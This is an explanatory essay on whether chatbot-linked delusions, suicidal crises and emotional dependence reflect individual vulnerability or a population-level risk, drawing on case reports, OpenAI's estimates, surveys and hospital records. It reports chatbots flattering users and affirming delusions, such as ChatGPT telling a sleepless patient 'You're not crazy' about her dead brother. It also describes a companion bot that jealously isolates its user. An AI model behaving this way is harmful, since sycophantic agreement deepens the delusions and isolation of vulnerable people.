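# Chatbot mental health harms: individual vulnerability or a population-level risk

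## Two explanations of who is harmed and why

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known, are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adjust the models, partly by having people rate their answers. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week for work and study, but also for company, comfort and advice. Some have become delusional, suicidal or dependent during prolonged use, and since 2023 journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers have described their cases in growing detail.

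There are two competing explanations for why some chatbot users are harmed. On the individual-vulnerability account, people are harmed mainly because of an illness, a predisposition or a difficult period in their lives. On the population-level account, a product's design and reach produce a rate of harm, much as a road has an accident rate, and the sensible response is to measure that rate and lower it across all users. The two accounts lead to different safety targets, which are quantities that a company or regulator commits to keeping above or below a stated level.

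### The harms in dispute

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, screened 3,137 articles and included 119. The harms they map range from privacy breaches to weaker study skills, but the dispute here concerns delusions, suicidal crises and emotional reliance. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) warns that people already stretch the term to cover mania without psychosis and intense attachment. Emotional reliance means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

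The evidence on these harms is uneven. Only seven of the 119 articles deal with psychosis. Six of them are conceptual, and in the seventh the researchers sent scripted messages to chatbots and graded the replies. Much of the work on people who bring a crisis to a chatbot has the same design, which can show that a chatbot sometimes answers badly but not what a real person does after reading the answer. Emotional reliance has the largest literature, with 36 articles, but 19 of those only report correlations at a single point in time. One team followed 3,843 adolescents across two points in time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Another team used its own questionnaire to class 76% of 1,000 users as lightly or moderately dependent, a figure that must depend heavily on where the researchers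 set the threshold. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between chatbot use and harm often remains unclear. They also deliberately excluded studies of benefits, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### "A small percentage"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the vulnerability account its best-known wording in August 2025. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to, with GPT-5, and users were complaining loudly. Altman wrote in a post that most users can keep reality apart from fiction and role-play, "but a small percentage cannot"; *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces almost all of it. He said that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state, and that its general principle would be to treat adult users like adults. That same month he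 told the newsletter Platformer that "a very small percentage" of people were in parasocial relationships with chatbots, meaning one-sided bonds like the one a fan may have with a celebrity.

The rest of Altman's post fits the account less well. He called the encouragement of delusion an extreme case with a fairly clear remedy. He worried more about people who feel better after each conversation but unknowingly drift away from their longer-term well-being, and he did not limit this concern to fragile users.

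Carlbring and Andersson (2025), two psychologists working in Sweden, make the clinical argument for vulnerability in their commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. People with psychosis have always built their delusions out of the media around them. Patients believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, then from television, and later from websites. Carlbring and Andersson therefore regard AI psychosis as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". They do grant one real difference, which is that chatbots reply and books and films do not. Those replies tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with and flatter the user even when this makes them less accurate, whereas a therapist would gently decline to go along with a delusion.

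The case is also stronger because psychosis and suicide have a background rate, meaning how often they occur among comparable people who do not use the product. In a user base of hundreds of millions, many people would fall ill in any given month even if chatbots had no effect, and a good number of them would be using a chatbot at the time. Their chat logs would look harrowing whether or not the chatbot contributed. *An Echo Chamber of One* includes the possibility that underlying risk factors cause the illness and the chatbot supplies only the content of the delusion. The study of adolescents also supports the case, because it suggests that distress may lead people to chatbots in the first place.

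Under the vulnerability account, the product still bears some responsibility. Carlbring and Andersson want software that detects early signs of psychosis and staff who can step in, which are measures for people at risk. They also want less automatic agreement and fewer humanlike cues in the interface, which would affect every user.

### A rate across all users

On 29 January 2026, more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy met at an online workshop organised by the Delft Digital Ethics Centre with support from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) lists their three recommendations. Governments, health systems and industry should recognise the use of generative AI as "a public mental health concern", and their response should cover all such tools, including those not designed for mental health. Developers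 and regulators should include mental health in impact assessments and monitoring, and track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence as well as short-term clinical measures. Anyone who makes a tool for mental health support should design it with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people.

These recommendations address the technology's effects on its users as a whole and do not single out any type of user for protection. They are expert judgement from a one-day meeting, with no new measurement of how many people are harmed. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) has the same gap. It attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to features such as sycophancy, humanlike design and the prolonging of conversations, but finds little scientific evidence so far for causal connections that hold across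 the population.

The account is strongest on two points of logic. First, a small percentage of a very large user base is still many people. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress. This figure is a prevalence, the share of people in a state during some period, and not a count of people whom the product harmed. Estimating that count requires the excess risk, which is the rate among users minus the background rate, provided the product causes the difference. Second, when a developer makes a model more ready to agree, the change reaches millions of people within days. Those people are as vulnerable as they were the week before, so their vulnerability cannot explain a subsequent rise in new cases.

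### Jutla and Pierre on a case from San Francisco

Two American physicians have debated this question using a single patient's case. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder but no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours on call without sleep, and while taking a prescription stimulant, she began using GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she came to suspect that he had left behind a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT's replies at first included warnings that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. As she continued through another sleepless night, they also included references to emerging "digital resurrection tools"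 and the reassurance "You're not crazy." Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

Three months later she fell ill again. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept little while travelling, and she was again using ChatGPT heavily. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues saw support for both explanations. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. But from the logs before the first admission, they concluded that the chatbot had then helped the delusion to form, in a way that a television set never does. They proposed two warning signs: immersion, meaning long use at the expense of human contact, and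 deification, meaning treating the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence. Their advice for prevention covered sleep, breaks from devices, better "AI literacy", regulation and safer products.

Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University replied in a 2026 letter to the journal, objecting that deification and poor literacy sound like mistakes by the user. Researchers have known since ELIZA, a simple conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, that a text interface gives people a powerful impression of a mind, even when they know better. Companies chose that interface anyway. They gave their products mystical-looking logos, and their chief executives likened the systems to PhD-level experts and Nobel laureates. Someone who then treats a chatbot as an oracle is seeing it as it was marketed, and will probably keep subscribing. Jutla feared that talk of literacy would shift responsibility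 from developers to users, as he believes the gambling industry did. His best evidence was Ms. A, whom the case report itself credits with a firm understanding of how language models work.

Joseph Pierre, the report's lead author, agreed in his reply that prevention needs changes to products as well as to habits. He added tobacco and guns to the comparison, as industries where makers and consumers ideally share responsibility but makers have seldom accepted costly safety measures until regulators or courts forced them to. Users had protested when OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5, which suggested to him that what makes some people vulnerable to AI-associated psychosis also gives the product its mass appeal. He did not expect companies to make safer, less lucrative products voluntarily, given that appeal, a White House opposed to regulation, and an industry still struggling to turn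 a profit. He also thought psychosis might be an early sign of a broader problem, in which chatbots feed ordinary false beliefs such as conspiracy theories and propaganda.

Ms. A's history does not fully support either man's explanation. Her expertise did not protect her, which counts against literacy as a remedy. But she was sleepless, on stimulants and by her own description prone to magical thinking, and she relapsed with a model that went along with her less readily. As for mass appeal, a protest is evidence that some users loved the old model, but not of how many did or whether they missed its flattery. If Pierre is nevertheless right, a company could not remove the danger to a few users without taking away something that many enjoy.

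### Sick individuals and sick populations

Physicians faced this problem long before chatbots. In a lecture published in 1985 as "Sick individuals and sick populations", the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated two easily confused questions, why a particular person falls ill and why a population has so much of the illness. His main example was blood pressure, which varied about as much among middle-aged London civil servants as among Kenyan nomads, probably for similar, largely genetic, reasons. Even a complete explanation of that variation would not explain why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads. The whole London distribution was higher because of something about life in London.

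Rose drew a lesson for research that applies directly to a product with near-universal use. Suppose everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Any study comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would conclude that the disease was genetic, since smoking could not distinguish the two groups. The closer chatbots come to being everywhere, the more a comparison of troubled and untroubled users will turn up only the traits of the troubled. Findings of that sort fit the vulnerability account and do nothing to refute the other one. (Exposure to chatbots is not yet uniform, of course. People differ in their hours of use and in which model they talk to, and researchers can still exploit that.)

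One of two ways to prevent disease, the high-risk strategy, is to find the people most likely to come to harm and protect them. Rose acknowledged that the help suits the person, that patient and doctor both have a reason to try, and that scarce resources go where the need is greatest. The strategy's weakness is that it is hard to predict who will come to harm. In a British heart disease project, the men at highest risk, who had both the standard risk factors and early signs of disease, made up 2% of the sample. Only 22% of them had a heart attack over five years, and 88% of all the heart attacks happened to other men.

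The population strategy is to lower everyone's exposure or risk a little, without singling anyone out. It can work because many people at low risk can together produce more cases than a few people at high risk, a pattern known as the prevention paradox. In Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, the risk for any one mother under 30 was tiny, yet mothers under 30 had 51% of the affected babies because they had most of the babies, while mothers of 40 and over had 13%. Rose himself used the name for a corollary, that a measure which does a population much good offers little to each person who takes part. People therefore have little reason to put up with the measure, and a small side effect can cancel the gain. In one trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved. Rose therefore wanted stronger proof of safety for adding a new protective measure than for removing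 an abnormal exposure. By that standard, making a model flatter its users less should require less proof of safety than inserting crisis messages into everyone's conversations.

The evidence that this applies to mental health is incomplete. Rose (1993), in *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, argued that psychiatrists should ask how much of a disorder a patient has rather than whether the patient has it. From one American survey, he estimated that as much as three-quarters of the social disability linked to depression might fall on people below the threshold for a diagnosis. But his evidence that a whole population shifts together covered only alcohol, dementia and scores on a general questionnaire about distress. He thought the same was likely for aggression and depression, but he did not show it for delusions. That gap matters for chatbots because emotional reliance plausibly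 varies by degree across the whole population, while psychosis may not.

### The arithmetic of the many and the few

The prevention paradox depends on how large the majority's excess risk is. In an invented example, 1 million of 100 million users are vulnerable and have an excess risk of 50 per 100,000, which produces 500 cases. The other 99 million have an excess risk of 1 per 100,000, which produces 990 cases, about two-thirds of the total. If the majority's excess risk were 0.2 per 100,000, it would produce only 198 cases, and the vulnerable minority would account for most of the harm.

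| | Others at 1 per 100,000 | Others at 0.2 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 1 million vulnerable users | 500 | 500 |
| Cases among 99 million others | 990 | 198 |
| Others' share of all cases | 66% | 28% |
| Cases prevented by fully protecting half of the vulnerable | 250 | 250 |
| Cases prevented by cutting everyone's excess risk by a fifth | 298 | 140 |

The majority is 99 times as large as the minority, so it produces more cases whenever its risk is more than 1/99 of the minority's, which here is about 0.5 per 100,000. The better strategy also depends on the risk in each group, as the last two rows show. Rates of 1 and 0.2 per 100,000 would both seem negligible to an individual user, and telling them apart takes very large studies.

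In a second example, a trait such as emotional reliance follows a bell curve across users, and anyone scoring more than two standard deviations above the mean counts as a case. That is 2.3% of people. If a product moves the whole curve up by 0.1 standard deviations, a change hardly any user would notice, the share above the line rises to 2.9%. Among 100 million users, that means roughly 600,000 more cases, an increase of about a quarter. With the line at three standard deviations, the share would rise by almost two-fifths, so the proportional effect is larger for more severe states. Most of the new cases were already just below the line and have moved only a little.

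In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) looked for this pattern in samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. Average alcohol intake predicted the prevalence of heavy drinking almost perfectly, with a correlation Rose later gave as 0.97. Part of that correlation is built in, because heavy drinkers raise their population's average. A chatbot also need not affect everyone equally. If it pushed 1% of users up by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the mean would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, and most studies would report no effect.

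Rose may also have underrated the high-risk strategy. Skinner, Occhipinti and colleagues (2023), in *Population-level effectiveness of alternative approaches to preventing mental disorders*, built a mathematical model of young people aged 12 to 24, who move from health to mild symptoms and then to full disorders. They used effect sizes from published trials to compare three programmes. In the model, 7.80% of young people initially have a disorder. A programme for everyone reduces that to 6.55%, while one for healthy young people with known risk factors reduces it only to 7.17%, much as Rose would have predicted. But a programme for those who already have mild symptoms reduces it to 5.93%, the lowest of the three. Everyone who develops a disorder in the model has mild symptoms first, so this programme can reach all of them. The counterpart for chatbots would be to watch for conversations that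 are starting to go wrong instead of guessing in advance which users are fragile. Its success would depend on whether crises build up visibly, and on whether a company can spot them without flagging many people who are fine.

### Why both accounts can be true

The two explanations are compatible, because a person's vulnerability and the product can both be causes of the same case. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019) illustrate this in *Types of causes* with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that leads to intellectual disability. The disease requires both certain genes and a diet containing a lot of phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Nearly everybody eats such a diet and few people carry the genes, so practically all the variation in who gets the disease is genetic, yet changing the diet prevents it.

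The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman developed the general model in 1976. An illness occurs when a set of component causes is complete, and removing any one component stops that set from producing it. *The causal pie model* includes his example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power station. There would be no light without any one of them, so each is in that sense wholly responsible for it, and the responsibility adds up to 500%.

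Suppose 100 people became delusional while using a chatbot. If every case needed both the chatbot and a vulnerable person, removing either would have prevented all 100, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each caused. Real cases are probably a mixture. Perhaps 60 needed both, 30 would have happened to those vulnerable people anyway, and 10 would have happened to anybody who used the product that way. There would then have been 70 fewer cases without the chatbot and 90 fewer without the vulnerability. These shares add up to 160% because the 60 cases that needed both are counted twice. A doctor who stresses vulnerability and a regulator who stresses the chatbot therefore do not contradict each other, though the regulator has an advantage because a product is usually easier to change than a person.

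Several researchers now think that chatbot harms arise from an interaction between the user and the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, the user's belief hardens, and the hardened belief becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to next. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user whose level of paranoia varied and another played the chatbot. They found that paranoia on each side raised it on the other. Since the "user" was also a language model, the experiment is better evidence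 about chatbots than about people. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with existing mental illness to be at greater risk, and also call the matter a public health concern.

### Worse off than in which world?

A claim that a chatbot harmed someone compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count it as harm if a person ends up worse off overall than they would have been either without the chatbot or with one designed more responsibly. Their example is a companion chatbot that jealously discourages its user from seeing friends. The design harms even a user who was already lonely if a better-designed companion would not have deepened their isolation.

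Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot can give the opposite answer from comparing it with a better design. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people in some group would reach a suicidal crisis in a year without chatbots, that 9 do with the present product because it comforts some of them, and that only 7 would with a better one. Among 100 million such users, 1,000 fewer people reach a crisis with the present product than would without chatbots, so its excess risk by that comparison is negative. But 2,000 more reach a crisis than would with the better design. A company could correctly cite the first figure, and a plaintiff could correctly cite the second.

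Defenders of the vulnerability account usually ask whether the person would have fallen ill without a chatbot. Critics of design, including Jutla, ask whether the person would have fallen ill with a better one. These are separate questions in the case of Ms. A, who was grieving, taking stimulants, and had gone 36 hours without sleep followed by another sleepless night. The first is whether she would have become psychotic with no chatbot available, and the second is whether she would have done so with one that consistently held to the fact that her brother was dead. Her relapse with GPT-5 comes closest to testing the second question, but it is a poor test because she had also lost sleep again, gone back on the stimulant, and stopped taking the drug that had made her well.

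## OpenAI's weekly count of ChatGPT users in crisis

The nearest thing to a rate of mental health crises among chatbot users is a set of estimates in OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Diel and colleagues cite this second figure as severe distress. Another 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

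ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion, if the shares are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
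| Heightened attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. At 800 million users, the number of people with at least one kind of sign could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to about 3 million, if nobody is in more than one.

The message shares give a rough idea of how often signs of these states appear in an affected user's messages. If 0.07% of users send the 0.01% of messages that suggest psychosis or mania, each of them sends about one-seventh as many such messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented figure), that would be three messages. The same calculation does not work for suicide, because OpenAI's user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal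 thoughts.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for identifying sensitive conversations, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then looked for matching conversations in real traffic. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its detection system in order to miss fewer real cases, and because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the result substantially. The company calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as it refines the taxonomies, its methods mature and users' behavior changes. It also says later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10% next year would therefore be hard to interpret, since it could reflect a change in method rather than in users' behavior.

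The post gives no sample size or error rate for any of the shares. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the chatbot's response was good, not whether the user was in crisis. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published more detail about its 2025 study of emotional conversations than OpenAI did about its count. The study drew on 4,459,238 randomly sampled chats from two weeks in April. Researchers labelled some conversations by hand and revised their definitions until Claude's labels agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. But the study sorted conversations by topic and did not estimate how many users were in crisis.

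More than a year later, OpenAI's figures still appear to be the only ones of their kind. Anthropic has published test results on how its models respond to people at risk, but not the share of its users who are at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure only exposure, and the heaviest users could be in severe trouble even if average use is low.

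The estimate for 1.2 billion users applies shares measured in a smaller and different user base. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users have become more global and diverse, and that they use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Somebody who opens ChatGPT every day has more chances to reveal distress in a given week than somebody who opens it once a week. More frequent use alone could therefore raise the weekly share, with no change in anyone's mental health. The models have also changed, which could move the share in either direction.

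### Caused, worsened, eased or merely heard

A sign is weaker evidence than a diagnosis, and the estimates don't show how it arose. Someone whose messages suggest psychosis may have been ill for ten years and be using ChatGPT to plan meals, or the illness may have begun during the conversation. *An Echo Chamber of One* makes the narrower point that the 0.07% figure does not separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

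There is direct evidence that many people with suicidal thoughts bring existing distress to a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of 202 people, 95% of whom had received a mental health diagnosis at some time. In the past year, 52% of respondents had had suicidal thoughts and 45% had used AI for emotional support often or very often. Most were also in therapy or on medication, though 15% had received no professional care in the past year. The survey doesn't measure how common such people are among chatbot users, because the researchers were specifically studying people with mental health problems. But it does show that there are people who would be counted in OpenAI's 0.15% even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

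The chatbot may also help some of them. In a study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that people's messages typically became more positive over the course of a chat, which it took to suggest that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. That reading is a little generous, because the study did not measure how people felt after the conversation ended, and Altman worried about people who feel better after each chat but worse over the months. Averages also hide the conversations that went badly. Still, the chatbot may have calmed some of the 1.2 million, and OpenAI's method would count them the same way as people the chatbot made worse.

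To estimate excess risk, OpenAI would need a comparison. It could, for instance, randomly assign similar users to two versions of the model and compare the share who later showed signs of crisis. The October post does compare versions, but by how often their responses fell short of the company's standards. This measures the chatbot's behavior, which could improve without any change in users' mental states.

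### A week and a year

Platformer compared OpenAI's figures with one from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, which reported that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Most of the 84-fold gap between that rate and OpenAI's figure for suicidal ChatGPT users comes from how the two numbers are calculated, rather than from a real difference in risk.

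The 12.6% counts everyone who had such thoughts at any time in a year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a single week. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8%. For psychosis and mania, the yearly share would be between 0.07% and 3.6%.

The true figure in that range depends on how long people keep showing signs. In a steady state, prevalence equals the rate of new cases multiplied by their average duration. If signs of psychosis or mania last four weeks on average, a quarter of the 0.07% are new each week, and just under 1% of users would show signs at some point in the year. If they last 26 weeks, the yearly figure would be about 0.2%. Among 800 million users, that would be 7.7 million people in the first case and 1.7 million in the second. OpenAI has not said how many of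 the users who show signs one week show them again the next.

Suppose that each young American with serious suicidal thoughts has them in four weeks of the year. About 1% of young Americans would then have them in any given week, which is still more than six times OpenAI's 0.15%. The two figures cover different groups and measure different things, so the gap is not evidence that ChatGPT protects people. OpenAI's figure includes users of all ages around the world. Its category also requires explicit signs of planning or intent, which is much narrower than serious thoughts and leaves out a suicidal person who asks only for help with a spreadsheet.

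Estimates of psychosis have the same problem over an even longer period, because surveys often ask whether a person has ever had it. In one Dutch survey of 7,076 people, 1.5% had had a psychotic disorder and 4.2% had had at least one psychotic symptom. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled them, 12 million would have had a psychotic disorder at some point. Bipolar disorder, which accounts for most mania, affects very roughly one person in 150 or 200 at any time. That would be another 4 or 5 million users, though few of them are manic in a given week. Given these numbers, a count of 560,000 people with possible signs is not surprising, but it isn't reassuring either, because an excess of 50,000 within it would go unnoticed.

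### How many suicides to expect

Suicide is easier to handle because deaths have dates and most countries count them. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people from the same estimates. At that rate, a population of 800 million would have about 71,000 suicides a year, or 1,370 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. A population of 1.2 billion would have about 107,000 a year, or 2,050 a week.

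Estimates of suicides among users depend heavily on where the users live. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, so 800 million people could have between 32,000 and 92,000 suicides a year. An estimate based on the world rate is somewhat too low for actual users because that rate includes children, who seldom die by suicide and seldom have accounts.

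Altman had already made a similar estimate in September 2025, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people kill themselves each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it and then died (Fortune, 2025). His weekly total is slightly higher than WHO's figure of about 14,000, and the 10% is close to ChatGPT's share of the world's population at the time. His 1,500 and the 1,370 above are therefore the same estimate. Both assume that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so neither is a finding about ChatGPT. Altman also moved from people who use ChatGPT to people who may have discussed suicide with it, and nobody has published how many of those who died had done that.

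Altman did not use the number to excuse the company, though. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, and he wondered whether the model could have said something better or been more proactive. He was comparing ChatGPT with a better chatbot rather than with no chatbot.

Even if ChatGPT affected its users' suicide rate, the effect would be hard to detect in the world rate. If it raised the rate among its 800 million users by 5%, about 3,600 more people would die each year, and the world rate would rise from 8.9 to a little over 8.94 per 100,000. That rise is less than half the size of the fall between 2019 and 2021. A 5% reduction would be just as hard to detect. When Altman spoke, WHO's data ran only to 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have shown an effect of any size.

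The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week outnumber the suicide deaths expected that week among 800 million people by nearly 900 to one. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* mentions indications of more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, which would mean at least 27,000 attempts a week in a population of that size. Even if everyone who made those attempts had told ChatGPT about their plans that week, they would be only a small part of the 1.2 million.

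### "Extremely rare" and a million a week

OpenAI's explanation of its figures fits the vulnerability account. It described the conversations as "extremely rare" and wrote that mental distress is "universally present in human societies" and that some conversations will include it as more people use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, an Australian news report from The Daily Aus, gives the same percentages as 560,000 and 1.2 million people. It says the 1.2 million users talk about suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the number with any suicidal thoughts must be higher.

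Both descriptions are accurate, because how rare the problem sounds depends on the unit. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000 and in one user in 1,400 each week, and over a year perhaps in one user in 100. Neither description settles the dispute while the excess risk is unknown. The count is still useful for planning, because a company that has a million such conversations every week needs a good way of handling them, whatever caused the distress.

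### Scott Alexander's survey

Incidence, the rate at which new cases arise, would be more informative than a weekly share. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate it for AI psychosis by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published the result as *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not tell them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to take part. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes.

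Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. As a check, he asked how many people close to the respondents were identical twins or named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, compared with true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

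He then sorted the descriptions. Sixty-six were clear enough to use, and six of those did not sound psychotic at all (some were romances with a chatbot). The other 60 fell into four groups:

| What respondents described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness or bipolar disorder before the AI use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
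| No known risk factor, and odd new beliefs without a clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and a full psychosis | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, met Alexander's strict definition, which gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year. His range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 therefore reflects looser and stricter definitions, not statistical uncertainty. Because his estimate rests on six people, chance alone would allow a true rate from about a third to twice his estimate.

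Alexander acknowledged that friends may not notice a psychosis, that his readers are richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, and that two respondents might describe the same person. He offered the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and knew of no other attempt at the time. His check with twins and Michaels is clever, but it tests the easy part of the task, because people know their friends' names. They may not know whether a colleague has become delusional or whether a chatbot contributed, since both are matters of judgement and often private. If respondents knew the mental state of only 30 people each, the loose rate would be 1 in 1,600.

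Using the strict definition also prejudges the question in dispute, because it excludes everyone with a risk factor and therefore every case in which a vulnerability and a chatbot were both necessary. Nineteen people had a risk factor but no earlier psychosis, and they may well have avoided psychosis without the chatbot. Adding them to the six gives about 1 in 25,000. Alexander stressed that the "nightmare scenario" of a healthy person going fully psychotic was uncommon, but one could equally stress that 41 of the 60 had no known psychotic illness before.

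He thinks that eccentricity and psychosis lie on a continuum, and that chatbots can move people along it by making odd theories easier to pursue and by always agreeing. The 16 people with strange new beliefs and otherwise normal lives are consistent with this view. If he is right, delusion is more like blood pressure than Rose's own evidence could establish, and a small shift across all users would matter.

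The survey lacks a background rate. Countries that have counted first episodes of psychosis usually find about 25 per 100,000 people a year. Among Alexander's 623,400 people, that would be around 150 new cases a year even if AI caused none of them. By 2025, many of those patients would have used chatbots heavily, and some would have discussed their delusions with them. If a friend blamed the chatbot in one out of every 25 of these new cases, that would account for all six of the strict cases.

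## Psychosis linked to chatbots in hospital records

Scott Alexander's estimate depended on what his readers had noticed about their friends. Hospital records are a better source in that a clinician has examined each patient and researchers know how many patients' records they searched. Teams in Tennessee and Denmark each searched the records of a large psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. Each found only a few dozen patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed.

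### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026). To find out how common these delusions were, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched 578,058 records from 215,712 people who had received mental health care there (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). The records ran from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, to 15 April 2026.

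The researchers first ran a keyword search for notes that mentioned AI and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded chance matches, which left 73 patients in three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, and the researchers counted only this group as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The last 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third researcher settled the disagreements.

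The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013% of everyone in the search, or about 1 in 7,700.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28) | Neutral chatbot use (17) | Delusions about AI, no recorded use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% | 86% |
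| History of outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| Earlier suicide attempt | 18% | 41% | 32% |

The groups differ significantly only in the first two rows. The lack of a significant difference in clinical history is weak evidence that the groups had similar histories, because in groups this small even a large gap, such as the one between 57% and 82% for hospital stays, can fail to reach significance. The comparison also cannot show whether the 28 were more vulnerable than ordinary chatbot users, since all three groups consist of people with psychosis.

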